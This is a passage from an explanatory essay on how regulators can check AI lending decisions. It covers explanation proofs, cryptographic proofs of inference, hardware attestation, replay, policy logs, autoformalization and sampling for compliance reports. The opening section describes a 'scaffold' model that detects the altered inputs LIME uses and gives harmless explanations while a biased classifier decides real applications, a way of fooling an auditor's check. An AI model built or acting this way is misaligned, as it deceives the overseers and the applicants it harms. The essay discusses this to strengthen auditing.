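The scaffold passes because it is a single fixed function. The lender can commit to the detector and both classifiers together in January and never change them. In April, it runs this combined model on application 4711 and the 300 altered versions, and calculates LIME's coefficients correctly. Every statement in the proof is true, but the explanation still attributes the decision to income.

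The jointly chosen random numbers don't help, because the detector only has to recognise an altered application, which doesn't require knowing the samples in advance. ExpProof's experiments used much less noise than Slack and colleagues did, which makes a changed income harder to spot. But the experiments added noise to every feature, so the detector could look for a number of missed payments that no real applicant could have.

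Yadav and colleagues did not test the scaffold, but they acknowledge that their system cannot stop a lender from training a model to give harmless explanations for biased predictions. The public architecture offers some protection, since a regulator would ask why a credit model needs a detector and two classifiers. The lender could try to hide this structure by training an ordinary network to imitate the scaffold, but it is unclear how well a network with 16 hidden units per layer could imitate it.

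As a remedy, Yadav and colleagues suggest a proof of how the lender trained the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a common fine-tuning method takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a much faster proof, which takes 131 seconds for its largest model, plus roughly two minutes per billion parameters for the commitment. But this proof certifies only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, so it would not rule out a scaffold. Even a complete proof of training helps only if someone examines the training goal and the data.

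For the loan case, the regulator could ask for a simpler proof. The lender would prove the committed model's decision on application 4711 as it stands, and again with only the applicant's gender changed. Both versions look like real applications, so a scaffold that discriminates by gender would use its biased classifier for both, and the proofs would reveal the bias. This takes two runs of the model, compared with 301 for ExpProof. The regulator would have to choose plausible changes, because a man receiving maternity benefit might trigger the scaffold's detector.

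A correctly calculated explanation can be unfaithful even if the model wasn't built to deceive. Under the earlier rule that refuses anyone with a low income or more than one missed payment, LIME could give both features a coefficient of 0.2. ExpProof would certify those coefficients, but the applicant wouldn't learn from them that she has to correct both problems.

### Proofs for language models

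The loan officer's assistant has billions of parameters, so ExpProof's method is far too slow for it. But most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and cryptographers can efficiently verify long sums using a method called sumcheck.

Suppose the lender has committed to the four numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that their sum is 10. The formula g(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b produces these numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1. The regulator checks the sum as follows:

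1. The lender adds up the terms for b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 4 + 2a. The regulator calculates 4 for a = 0 and 6 for a = 1, which together make 10.
2. The regulator picks a random value for a, say 5. The lender's formula gives 14.
3. The lender sends the formula for the remaining variable, 8 − 2b. The regulator calculates 8 for b = 0 and 6 for b = 1, which make 14.
4. The regulator picks a random value for b, say 7. The formula gives −6, and the regulator checks this one value against the commitment: 3 + 5 − 14 = −6.

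If the lender had claimed a sum of 11, it would have needed a different formula in step 1, such as 4 + 3a. For a = 5, that formula gives 19 instead of the correct 14, and the lender would have to defend 19 until it conflicted with the commitment in step 4. The false claim would go undetected only if the regulator picked a value at which the true and false formulas agree. Real systems choose from so many values that this practically never happens. A sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds, and a hash of the lender's messages can supply the random values, so the regulator can check the finished proof without further contact with the lender.

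Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that it would take 18 days to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters produced a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumed a separate 803-second proof for each new token, but newer systems prove a whole text at once.

| System | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens; proof under 200 kB |
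| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; proof of 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second in batches of 24; proof of about 18.8 MB |

The systems ran on different processors and prove different things, so the table does not rank them. Anthropic developed FlashProve, but the figures for it come from the paper on a competing system, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token. That might be enough if the assistant's recommendation is one word, but it would not cover the reasoning trace. Sable's proofs cover the entire reply, including the random choices, which follow from a seed the server did not choose.

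Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If a regulator tested the assistant on 200 altered applications of that length, proving every run would cost about 13 dollars and take about five hours of computing. An application with many pages of bank statements might need 16,384 tokens, which take 398 seconds to prove. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary high-volume services. A lender with a few hundred refusals a day has a much smaller workload than those services.

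Sable's proof applies to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, so it is useful only if the lender used that version in April. The ordinary model could give a different reply. On a standard text collection, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. The proof is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open-weight models.

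A regulator with a valid proof doesn't have to trust the lender's account of the calculation, but it still relies on cryptographic assumptions and on the software that translates the model into equations. Solberg notes that FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked security proof, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement it. The commitment must also belong to the right model. For an open-weight model under Sable, the regulator can download the weights and calculate the commitment itself.

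Some researchers reduce the computation needed by checking less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the whole run and then proves only a sample of the model's layers. The method was run on a model with 70 billion parameters, although most of the paper's timings come from a single run. If the lender altered one of 80 layers and the regulator checked eight at random, the regulator would miss the change nine times in ten. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a run's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and discloses only some of them. By comparison, it measured 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method replaces cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how well those values distinguish one model from another.

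### Attestation by hardware

Alternatively, the server's hardware can report which program it is running. When the server loads the loan assistant into a protected environment, the hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a private key from the manufacturer. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If the signed statement also includes the hash of the decision record for application 4711, it links that record to the program.

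The Internet-Draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes attaching evidence to audit records that lets auditors establish what was running, and in what configuration, at the time of an action. It distinguishes this from registration with a transparency service, which provides no information about the software that wrote a record, but the two can be combined.

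Attestation could reveal the failed overnight update. If the server was still running model 3.1 when it refused application 4711, the signed hash would be the hash of 3.1, while the lender's record named 3.2. But the hash has to cover the model's weights. If it covers only a program that loads weights from a disk, the lender could replace the weights without changing the attestation.

Xia and colleagues point out that the regulator has to trust the hardware manufacturer and the design of the protected environment. The regulator may also depend on a separate service that evaluates the hardware's evidence and issues the result. If the lender runs that service, the regulator should ask for the original evidence. The word "attestation" can mislead, because Kuehlewind and Birkholz also use it for a system's signed claims about itself. In a compliance report, "attested" may therefore mean only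 that the lender signed a statement about the loan assistant.

According to Xia and colleagues, attestation is fast because the server runs the model normally and doesn't have to compute a proof. But attestation does not show that the approved program is honest, since a scaffold would also have a genuine signature and the expected hash.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

The regulator can also replay the decision by running the stored application through the same model. With the two-term formula, application 4711 will score 10 every time. A language model may give a different answer, partly because it usually picks its words with some randomness. The lender can store the random seed to address this, but the results may still differ.

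The remaining cause is rounding. Computers usually store a model's intermediate values with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

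A server often processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the processor divides up its additions. The model may therefore compute slightly different values for application 4711 on a busy morning than on a quiet evening. This usually has no visible effect, but if "approve" and "refuse" are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change the decision. It can also change one word early in the reasoning trace, which may change the rest of the trace because each word depends on the ones before it.

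A single replay that gives a different answer is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and a dishonest lender could blame any mismatch on rounding. But the regulator could repeat the run many times. If the assistant recommended refusal in 499 of 500 replays but had recommended approval in April, rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

The lender can prevent the problem by making the calculation deterministic, so that the same input and seed always give the same output. One way is to fix the order of the additions, which is slower because the processor can no longer use the fastest arrangement for each group of requests. Another is to calculate with whole numbers, as Solberg does. In whole numbers, 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,008 in any order. However, this makes the model less accurate. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 8.3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts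 text. On two other models, the loss on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics was at most 1.7 percentage points.

Other methods tolerate small differences. One, TOPLOC, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, which a regulator with the same model can compare with its own. Solberg describes this check as approximate and statistical. A wide tolerance avoids false accusations but might let the lender use a slightly cheaper version of the model.

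A regulator with the weights and suitable hardware can do the replay itself, without trusting anyone else's calculation. If several companies do it instead, the regulator has to rely on at least one of them being honest. For the whole-number version of an open-weight model, replay is also much faster than producing a proof. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation, so a replay of 4,096 tokens would take about two seconds. A proof is more useful to an applicant or a small authority without such hardware, because one processor core can check it in less than a minute without the weights.

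| Method | What the regulator must still trust | Would it reveal that model 3.1 ran instead of 3.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The cryptography, the proof software and the source of the commitment | Only if the two models give different results |
| Hardware attestation | The manufacturer, the protected environment and whoever evaluates the evidence | Yes, if the signed hash covers the weights |
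| Replay by the regulator | Its own hardware and its copy of the weights | Only if the two models give different results |

Proof and replay don't reveal the failed update because both show what model 3.2 does with application 4711, and that model would also have refused the applicant. She may not mind, since the stated model does lead to the stated result. A regulator investigating how the lender manages its systems would want an attestation from the morning of the decision. All three methods start from the recorded inputs, so none would reveal a credit agency's mistake about the applicant's missed payments.

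## Showing which policy was applied

The regulator may know that model 3.2 processed application 4711, but the model may not have made the decision. Many credit models return only a score, and the lender then applies a written policy to approve or refuse the application. In this version of the case, model 3.2 is a complicated model that gives the applicant a score of 612, and under policy 7 the lender must refuse anyone who scores below 620.

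A decision conforms to a policy if the policy in force at the time prescribes that outcome for the facts of the case. Showing this is different from explaining the model. The statement "She scored 612 and the limit was 620" can be correct even if nobody knows why she scored 612. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between verifying a decision and verifying its explanation. Conformity is usually easier to check, because the regulator can apply a written rule again.

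### Replaying policy 7

Suppose the lender approves a loan under policy 7 if the applicant meets three conditions. The decision record would need the exact text of the policy, its hash, the inputs, the result of each condition and the outcome:

| Condition in policy 7 | Input for application 4711 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is at least 18 | 34 | Met |
| She has no open insolvency proceedings | None | Met |
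| She scores at least 620 | 612 | Not met |

The regulator first hashes the policy text and compares the result with the hash in the record. As a simplified example, suppose the policy text is just its version number, 7, followed by its limit, 620. This gives 7620, which has a toy hash of 54. If someone later changed the limit in the archived text to 650, the hash would be 84 and would no longer match the record. The regulator then applies the three conditions to the inputs and checks each result, then the outcome, against the record.

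The results of the individual conditions are worth storing because an outcome can match the policy by accident. If the software had misread the applicant's age as 14, it would still have refused her, and a regulator who compared only the outcomes would miss the error. The applicant can also see from the results that eight more points would have got her the loan.

### Five minutes past nine

The lender's management adopts version 8 of the policy, which lowers the limit to 600 and takes effect at 09:00 on 14 April. The server doesn't load the new version until noon, so at 09:05 it evaluates application 4711 under version 7 and refuses it. The record contains version 7, the hash 54, the score 612 and a refusal. When the regulator replays the decision in November, everything matches the record, even though the lender should have approved the loan under version 8.

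Three policies are involved in any such decision, and they can differ:

- the recorded policy, which is the version listed in the decision record;
- the executed policy, which is the set of rules that the software evaluated;
- the policy in force, which is the version that the lender had made binding for that application at that time.

With a score of 612, the possible combinations on that morning are:

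| Recorded | Executed | In force | Outcome | Replay under the recorded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 8 | Refusal (wrong) | Refusal, which matches |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | Refusal (wrong) | Approval, which doesn't match |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | Approval (right) | Refusal, which doesn't match |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Approval (right) | Approval, which matches |

Checking for a match therefore doesn't show whether the decision was right. In the third row, only the label is false, and the applicant still gets the loan she was entitled to.

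For the recorded policy, the regulator needs a protected decision record and a policy text that fits the hash in it.

The executed policy is harder to establish because, as with models 3.1 and 3.2, replay can't distinguish versions that give the same result. The lender would refuse a score of 590 and approve a score of 640 under either version, so only scores from 600 to 619 give different results. The regulator could ask for every decision in that range made on 14 April. If the lender refused all those applicants until noon and afterwards approved those who met the other conditions, the regulator would have good evidence of when the server switched versions. Hardware attestation could show the switch directly if the signed hash covered the policy file.

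Which policy was in force depends on who adopted version 8, whether they had the power to, when it took effect and which applications it covered. Nothing on the server can establish these facts, so the regulator needs the adoption document, preferably one that the lender signed and registered with an outside service before 09:00. A commitment to the text wouldn't be enough on its own, because a draft can exist for months before anyone adopts it. The details can also reverse the result. If the applicant applied at 08:40 and version 8 covered only applications received from 09:00, the refusal was correct.

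The time of the decision matters just as much, and it comes from the lender's own clock. If the lender changed the recorded time from 09:05 to 08:59, the wrong refusal would look right. An outside timestamp from 09:06 wouldn't reveal the change, because it is consistent with both times. Emirdag's 300-second deadline would help, because the custodian would reject a record that arrived at 09:06 with a claimed time of 08:59.

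### What Open Policy Agent logs

Many organisations already keep such rules in a policy engine, a program that evaluates inputs against rules written as code and returns the result to other software. One widely used engine is Open Policy Agent, which is open source. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, a page of its documentation, the engine can report each decision to a server, to the console or to a custom plugin. An entry for application 4711 might look like this, slightly shortened:

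```
{
  "decision_id": "...",
  "bundles": { "lending": { "revision": "policy-7" } },
  "path": "lending/approve",
  "input": { "age": 34, "insolvency": false, "score": 612 },
  "result": false,
  "timestamp": "2026-04-14T09:05:00Z"
}
```

A bundle is a package of policy files, and the log records its revision at the time of evaluation. This is better evidence of which policy was executed than a version number added later by another program, because it comes from the engine that applied the rules. But the documented fields include neither a hash of the policy text nor the policy's effective date. The entry for 09:05 would correctly show version 7 but not that version 8 had replaced it. The regulator would also need the lender's archive of old bundles to find the text of version 7.

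Open Policy Agent can list the rules it evaluated successfully if those rules have identifiers. It can also store answers that might change later. For example, if the policy queried an insolvency register during the decision, a later replay could get a different answer from the register. The log therefore has a field for the original answer, intended for debugging and "decision replay".

Operators can configure the log in ways that make replay impossible. Masking rules remove or overwrite sensitive inputs. If the lender masks the score, nobody can check it against 620, although the entry still lists which fields the engine masked. Drop rules are more serious because they keep whole decisions out of the log. The documentation's example drops requests that the engine allowed, but a lender could write a rule that drops refusals. The engine also discards entries when they exceed a rate limit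 the operator has set, and it deletes the stored answers from an entry that is too large to upload. These features have legitimate uses, such as limiting the cost of logging and keeping passwords out of the log, but a regulator should ask for the logging configuration along with the log. The lender would still have to add signatures and outside registration, because the documented entries are not signed or linked to one another.

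### Mandates with an expiry date

A design by Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, puts more of the missing information into the rule itself. Racioppi's concern is AI agents that act through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools such as mail or payment services. Before an agent may act, a responsible person or organisation signs a mandate, modelled on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law. The mandate contains:

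- the agent, and the person or organisation it acts for;
- the tools the agent may use, with limits on the values it may enter;
- for each tool, whether the agent may act alone, must ask a human or may not act;
- optional quotas, such as a maximum total of payments;
- other conditions, such as times of day and the purpose of the action;
- the period in which the mandate is valid, and whether the agent may delegate to others.

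A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tools, checks every call and then permits it, sends it to a human or blocks it. It blocks any call for which it finds no valid mandate. The check doesn't use a language model. The limits use only a small set of comparisons, such as number ranges and fixed lists, so that the reason for each result fits on one line. The proxy then logs the call, the exact versions of the mandates, the outcome and the result of every condition, and links the record to the previous one in a hash chain.

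In the case of application 4711, the lender's credit director might sign a mandate that lets the loan assistant send refusals for scores up to 619 and expires on 14 April at 09:00. The proxy would then block the refusal at 09:05. The expiry time prevents the version 7 error if the director knows it when signing. Otherwise the director has to revoke the mandate, and the revocation has to reach the proxy. In Racioppi's design, the proxy blocks all calls if its list of revocations is older than a set limit. If the lender sets that limit at two hours, the proxy could still accept the old mandate at 09:05 because its list might predate the revocation.

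A mandate only gives permission, however, while a lending policy also creates obligations. Under version 8, the lender must approve an applicant who scores 612 and meets the other conditions. A new mandate that allows refusals only up to 599 would block a refusal letter to this applicant, but it would not make the assistant send an approval. The assistant also fills in the values that the proxy checks, so if it entered 590 for an applicant who had scored 612, the call would satisfy the mandate. Racioppi acknowledges that the conditions "bound *authority*, not *judgment*", so this kind of misuse is out of scope.

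*Mandato* describes a system under construction and a plan for testing it, but reports no measurements. The targets include a delay of no more than 5% of a tool's typical running time in 95% of calls, and a log record for every call even when parts of the system fail. The paper's claim that an auditor can verify that the log is complete without trusting the operator is too strong, because Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress records before the next outside timestamp.

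### The five-plane evidence record

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) deals more with what happens after the policy decision. A "plane" is a layer of the organisation's systems. The reasoning plane decides whether an agent may act, and four others (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. When the loan assistant wants to send a refusal letter, the reasoning plane applies the policy, the identity plane might issue a temporary password for the mail system, and the data plane might restrict the assistant to the file on 4711.

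Each decision produces one evidence record, which binds six things together:

| Part of the record | Example for application 4711 |
|---|---|
| The chain of people and agents who delegated authority, with the limits at each step | The credit director authorised the officer, who authorised the assistant |
| The decision, with instructions for the four other planes | Send the letter, using only this applicant's data |
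| The policy clauses invoked | "The applicant scores at least 620" |
| A report from each plane on whether it carried out its instruction | The mail system accepted the password |
| Identifiers of related records | The earlier query to the credit agency |
| A signature and a link to the other records | As in any hash chain |

The reports from the planes would show the regulator whether the decision was carried out, which a policy log does not record. An engine can correctly decide that the lender must approve a loan, and another system can still send a refusal.

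Tallam claims that anyone who re-evaluates the recorded delegation chain, action and clauses will get the same decision, but the algorithm in the same paper gives the same result only if the complete policy and the session state (what the agent has already done in that session) are also the same. Neither is among the six parts. Suppose the policy requires a loan officer to review the next refusal after 50 automatic ones in a session. A regulator who doesn't know how many automatic refusals came before application 4711 in that session can't check whether the assistant was allowed to refuse it alone. The regulator also needs the complete policy, because a clause that the software wrongly skipped won't appear among the clauses invoked. The definition also has no separate field for the policy's version or effective date.

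Tallam also argues that replay would expose a compromised reasoning plane, since its decisions would no longer match the recorded policy. That is true if the attacker changes only the decisions. If a server still applies version 7 at 09:05 and records version 7, its decisions will match the recorded policy.

Unlike Racioppi, Tallam tested part of the design, using a working policy core with a simulated agent and simulated planes. The software calculated the agent's authority correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than the delegator had. Decisions under a 32-clause policy took between 5 and 15 microseconds on average. A plain hash chain detected 88.2% of deleted records, missing those at the end of the chain, and adding signed notes of the chain's latest hash raised the figure to 100%. Tallam says the tests support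 the repeatability of decisions but gives no figure for decisions rerun from stored records. The whole design has not been tested with a real agent and real company systems.

### A score, a judgement and an opinion

All these systems take the score of 612 as given. The proofs in the previous section could show that model 3.2 produced it, but not what lowered it. Under US law, a low score isn't a sufficient reason, so a lender that can prove it followed policy 7 might still owe the applicant an explanation. The limit of 620 also makes sense only for the model it was set for. If the server was still running model 3.1, which might score the same applicant differently, the lender would have applied the correct limit to a score from the wrong model.

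Other policies contain words that have no agreed translation into code. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a way to check AI systems against written policies, gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples. Suppose version 8 also required the lender to refuse applicants whose rent was unreasonably high. The lender could define "unreasonably high" as more than 40% of income. Replay would show that the software applied the 40% limit, but people could still dispute whether 40% is unreasonable for a single mother in an expensive city. Or a loan officer could judge each case and enter "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Replay would show that the software used the officer's answer, but the regulator would have to ask the officer how she reached it.

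A lender can give a language model the policy and the file and ask whether the decision complied. The model can deal with vague words, but its answer is an opinion. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used both formal rules and a language model to check AI agents that handled customer requests for shops, airlines and telephone companies. They took the parts of each policy that software can enforce, wrote them in a formal language, corrected the rules by hand, and replayed the agents' logs against them. Replay determined exactly whether a tool call had broken a formal rule, and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed data. The language model read the logs, judged compliance with the full written policy, and flagged 9.7% of the conversations.

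The two methods gave different results once Sankar and colleagues enforced the formal rules. No forbidden call got through, but the judge still flagged 5.6% of conversations. Those flags may have been violations of parts of the policy that nobody had formalised, or they may have been errors. Sankar and colleagues call the judge's verdicts approximate, because it can miss evidence that the software checks, and because the same model was one of the agents under test and so graded its own work. If such a judge flagged the refusal of application 4711, the regulator would have a reason to look at the file, but the flag alone would not establish that the refusal broke the policy.

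### Translating a policy into logic

To replay a policy written in ordinary language, someone first has to turn it into code. Language models can now do much of this translation, which is called autoformalization, but it is hard to know whether the code means the same as the text.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test this by translating back and forth. Suppose the lender's policy says, "Refuse applicants who score below 600, unless a guarantor earns at least 3,000 euros a month." The test has four steps:

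1. A language model translates the sentence into logic: refuse if score < 600 and no guarantor earns ≥ 3,000.
2. The model translates the logic back into English, without seeing the original. Say it writes, "Refuse applicants who score below 600 and have no guarantor."
3. It translates the new sentence into logic: refuse if score < 600 and there is no guarantor.
4. A program called a solver searches for a case in which the two formulas disagree. It finds an applicant with a score of 590 and a guarantor who earns 2,000 euros. The first formula leads to a refusal, and the second doesn't.

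If the solver finds a disagreement, a language model looks for the faulty step and tries to repair it. Amrollahi and colleagues ran the test on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law:

| Rules | Model | Formulas agree without repair | Formulas agree after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Hunting and fishing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
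| Hunting and fishing | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

When Claude diagnosed the faults in GPT-5.2's translations, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for hunting and fishing.

These figures measure consistency, so they can't be read directly as error rates. The two formulas may differ because of a mistake in step 2 or 3, even when the first formula is correct. They can also match despite an error. If the model had dropped the 3,000 euros in step 1, the amount would have been missing from every later version, including both formulas. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore also used a separate language model to compare the original wording with the translation back into English. Among rules that had passed the solver's test, it classed about 16% of the pairs as unrelated or contradictory. This comparison also makes mistakes, particularly with legal text, but the figure is too high for a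 lender to rely on the solver alone.

The rules that no repair could fix tended to have exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depend on another value, or concepts the formal vocabulary had no term for. The first three are very common in lending policies. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, but a lending policy may define "income" on one page and use it on ten others.

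Other reported figures are even weaker evidence of accuracy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate an 88-rule policy for medical agents into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. An earlier project had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. In ordinary tasks with unrestricted tools, the translated rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent tried to change a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues present this as a strong result, but they measured how much the rules blocked, not how often blocking was correct. A policy that blocked every action would have produced the same result.

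Language models can overrate the translations they grade. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that published accuracy figures for translating mathematics were largely inflated for this reason. Lending policies are usually less precise than mathematical statements, so a bank has little reason to expect its translations to be easier to grade.

Commercial tools face the same problem. Amazon sells a service that translates statements into logic and checks them against a policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* says that when results are unexpected, the mathematical step is correct in most cases and customers should check the translation first. A regulator might welcome that the service reports an input as ambiguous when its translation models interpret the text differently.

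Disagreement between translations can also help improve the policy. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model repeatedly translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine to expose different readings of the same sentence. If a lender did this with "no more than two missed payments in the past year", some translations might count missed payments since 1 January and others might count them over the previous 12 months. The lender could then specify which period it meant before an applicant's loan depended on it.

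Even with a careful translation, it must be clear which text binds the lender. If management adopted the English version, replaying the code shows only that the lender applied its engineers' reading of that text, and a court would go back to the English. Management could adopt the code itself, which would remove the need for a translation, but the people approving it would have to understand it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied people reviewing changes to rules on who may use a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time unaided and 93% of the time with a tool that calculates which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. For the change from version 7 to version 8, a similar tool could report that the lender would now accept applicants with scores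 from 600 to 619 if they met the other conditions. Management could check that it intended this, and the regulator would know which files to request.

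## Compliance reports and the people who check them

Replaying policy version 7 can settle one refusal. A compliance report makes claims about a whole system or many of its decisions, often too many for a regulator to read every file. The lender's report includes the claim "All refusals in March followed policy version 7." That claim doesn't cover application 4711, which the lender refused in April, but the lender may still cite the claim to the applicant as evidence that its system works properly.

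### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers divide a statement like this into a claim, the records offered as evidence, and an argument explaining why those records would show that the claim is true. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. If the lender attaches only 1,200 log entries from March, each labelled "policy-7", it is assuming that these are all the refusals, that the labels are right and that the software applied the rules correctly.

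The regulator has to trace each assumption to a record:

| What has to be true | Record to check | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes every refusal in March | The sealed log and a count from outside it | An applicant has a refusal letter from March, but the log has no entry for her |
| The server used version 7 each time | The policy engine's own log | An entry names version 6 |
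| Version 7 requires a refusal for the recorded inputs | A replay of every entry | An applicant scored 640 and met the other conditions |
| The recorded inputs are correct | Identity documents, the insolvency register and the data behind the score | The register has no entry for an applicant recorded as insolvent |
| Version 7 was in force all month | The adoption documents for versions 7 and 8 | Version 8 took effect on 20 March |

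The last row goes beyond the literal wording, because a lender could truthfully write that its refusals followed version 7 even if that policy had been outdated all month.

Some of the words also need definitions. "March" could refer to the date of the decision or the date of the letter, which matters if the lender refuses a loan on 31 March and dates the letter 1 April. "Refusals" may or may not include people who asked for 10,000 euros and were offered 2,000. If the lender chooses the definitions after counting, it can choose the ones that give the best result.

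Software can replay all 1,200 entries quickly, so the regulator has no reason to replay only some of them. Comparing the inputs with identity documents and payslips takes a person much longer, so the regulator will probably need to check a sample.

### What 300 clean records show

Suppose the regulator picks 300 of the logged refusals at random, checks their inputs by hand and finds no fault. If a share p of all logged refusals were faulty, the probability of getting 300 clean records would be about:

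(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of records were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about one in twenty. A regulator who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no faults, dividing 3 by the number of records gives approximately the 95% upper limit on the fault rate.

| Records checked, all without fault | Fault rate, with 95% confidence |
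|---|---|
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A bank with a million refusals would also need about 300 clean records to reach the 1% limit. In this example the sample is a quarter of the log, so the true limit is slightly below 1%. If the regulator had found one fault among the 300, the limit would have risen to about 1.6%.

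A sample with no faults does not prove a claim about all the refusals. If three of the 1,200 refusals were faulty, a regulator checking 300 at random would miss all three 42% of the time. The lender could honestly write that a check of 300 randomly chosen refusals found no fault, but a fault rate just under 1% would still mean that as many as 11 people were refused on false data.

The regulator may also have reason to look at particular records, such as every refusal from the morning after a failed update. That is a good way to find faults, but the regulator can't use the fault rate from that morning as an estimate for the month.

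### Fifty refusals outside the log

Suppose the lender refused 1,250 people in March, and 50 of those refusals never entered the log. Neither a sample from the log nor a check of all 1,200 entries would find them. If all 50 were faulty and the rest were correct, the true fault rate would be 4%, four times the limit the regulator had just calculated. Merkle proofs don't help either, because they only cover records that someone submitted.

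The regulator needs to compare the log with a second list, a process called reconciliation. Suppose the lender's website numbers applications in order as they arrive and sends each applicant their number. In March it issued the numbers 2301 to 4300, so it received 2,000 applications. The log contains decisions on 1,950 of them, 1,200 refusals and 750 approvals, and the regulator can list the 50 numbers that have no decision.

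Some numbers may be missing only because the applicant withdrew or got an answer in April. The regulator should therefore ask the lender to account for each missing number, then write to some of the applicants. If they reply with copies of refusal letters, the sentence in the compliance report is based on an incomplete list.

Comparing application numbers is safer than comparing totals. If the log contained 1,950 real decisions and 50 test entries, its total would match the 2,000 applications, even though 50 applications had no logged decision.

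Application numbers are useful because applicants have them too, so the lender can't quietly withdraw one. But a lender that turned some people away before giving them a number would leave no gap in the numbering. The credit agency's list of queries is harder for the lender to influence, although it would omit anyone the lender refused before querying the agency.

### Matching log fields to articles of law

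Many compliance reports contain a table that matches records to legal duties. The lender's might look like this:

| Log field | Legal duty |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | AI Act, Article 12: recording of events |
| `reviewer_id` | AI Act, Article 26: human oversight |
| `reason_code` | GDPR, Article 15: meaningful information about the logic involved |

The regulator can easily check whether every record has these fields. But a loan officer who clicks through 400 refusals in ten minutes also fills in `reviewer_id` 400 times, and the code for low income fills in the third field even when missed payments caused the refusal. With this table, the lender claims that a completed field fulfils the duty listed beside it, and has to defend that claim like any other legal argument.

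In the preprint *Engineering Explainable AI Systems for GDPR-Aligned Decision Transparency* (2026), Goncalves and Correia describe how they build such a table. They start from a legal requirement, derive the minimum evidence that would demonstrate compliance in an audit, name the technical mechanism that produces it, and set a trigger for further review. For human oversight, the evidence is records of reviews and overrides, with notes on cases passed to someone more senior. Deciding what counts as the minimum evidence requires legal judgement. A court might also want to know how long the reviewer spent on each case, or whether the reviewer had the authority to overturn it.

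A compliance score can hide the expert judgement behind it. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) combine expert assessments of explanation methods' properties into a compliance score, which is intended to help practitioners see when a method may support a legal requirement. If a lender printed the score in its compliance report, readers might take it for a measurement of the lender's own compliance.

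### Does XAI-Compliance-by-Design work?

Goncalves and Correia developed their table into a full system in a longer article, *XAI-Compliance-by-Design* (2026). XAI stands for explainable AI. The system gives each run of the software an identifier and collects that run's data references, model, explanations and test results in one folder. A manifest lists the files with their hashes. Automatic checks then approve the run, hold it or refer it to a person, and record the reasons in a "decision dossier".

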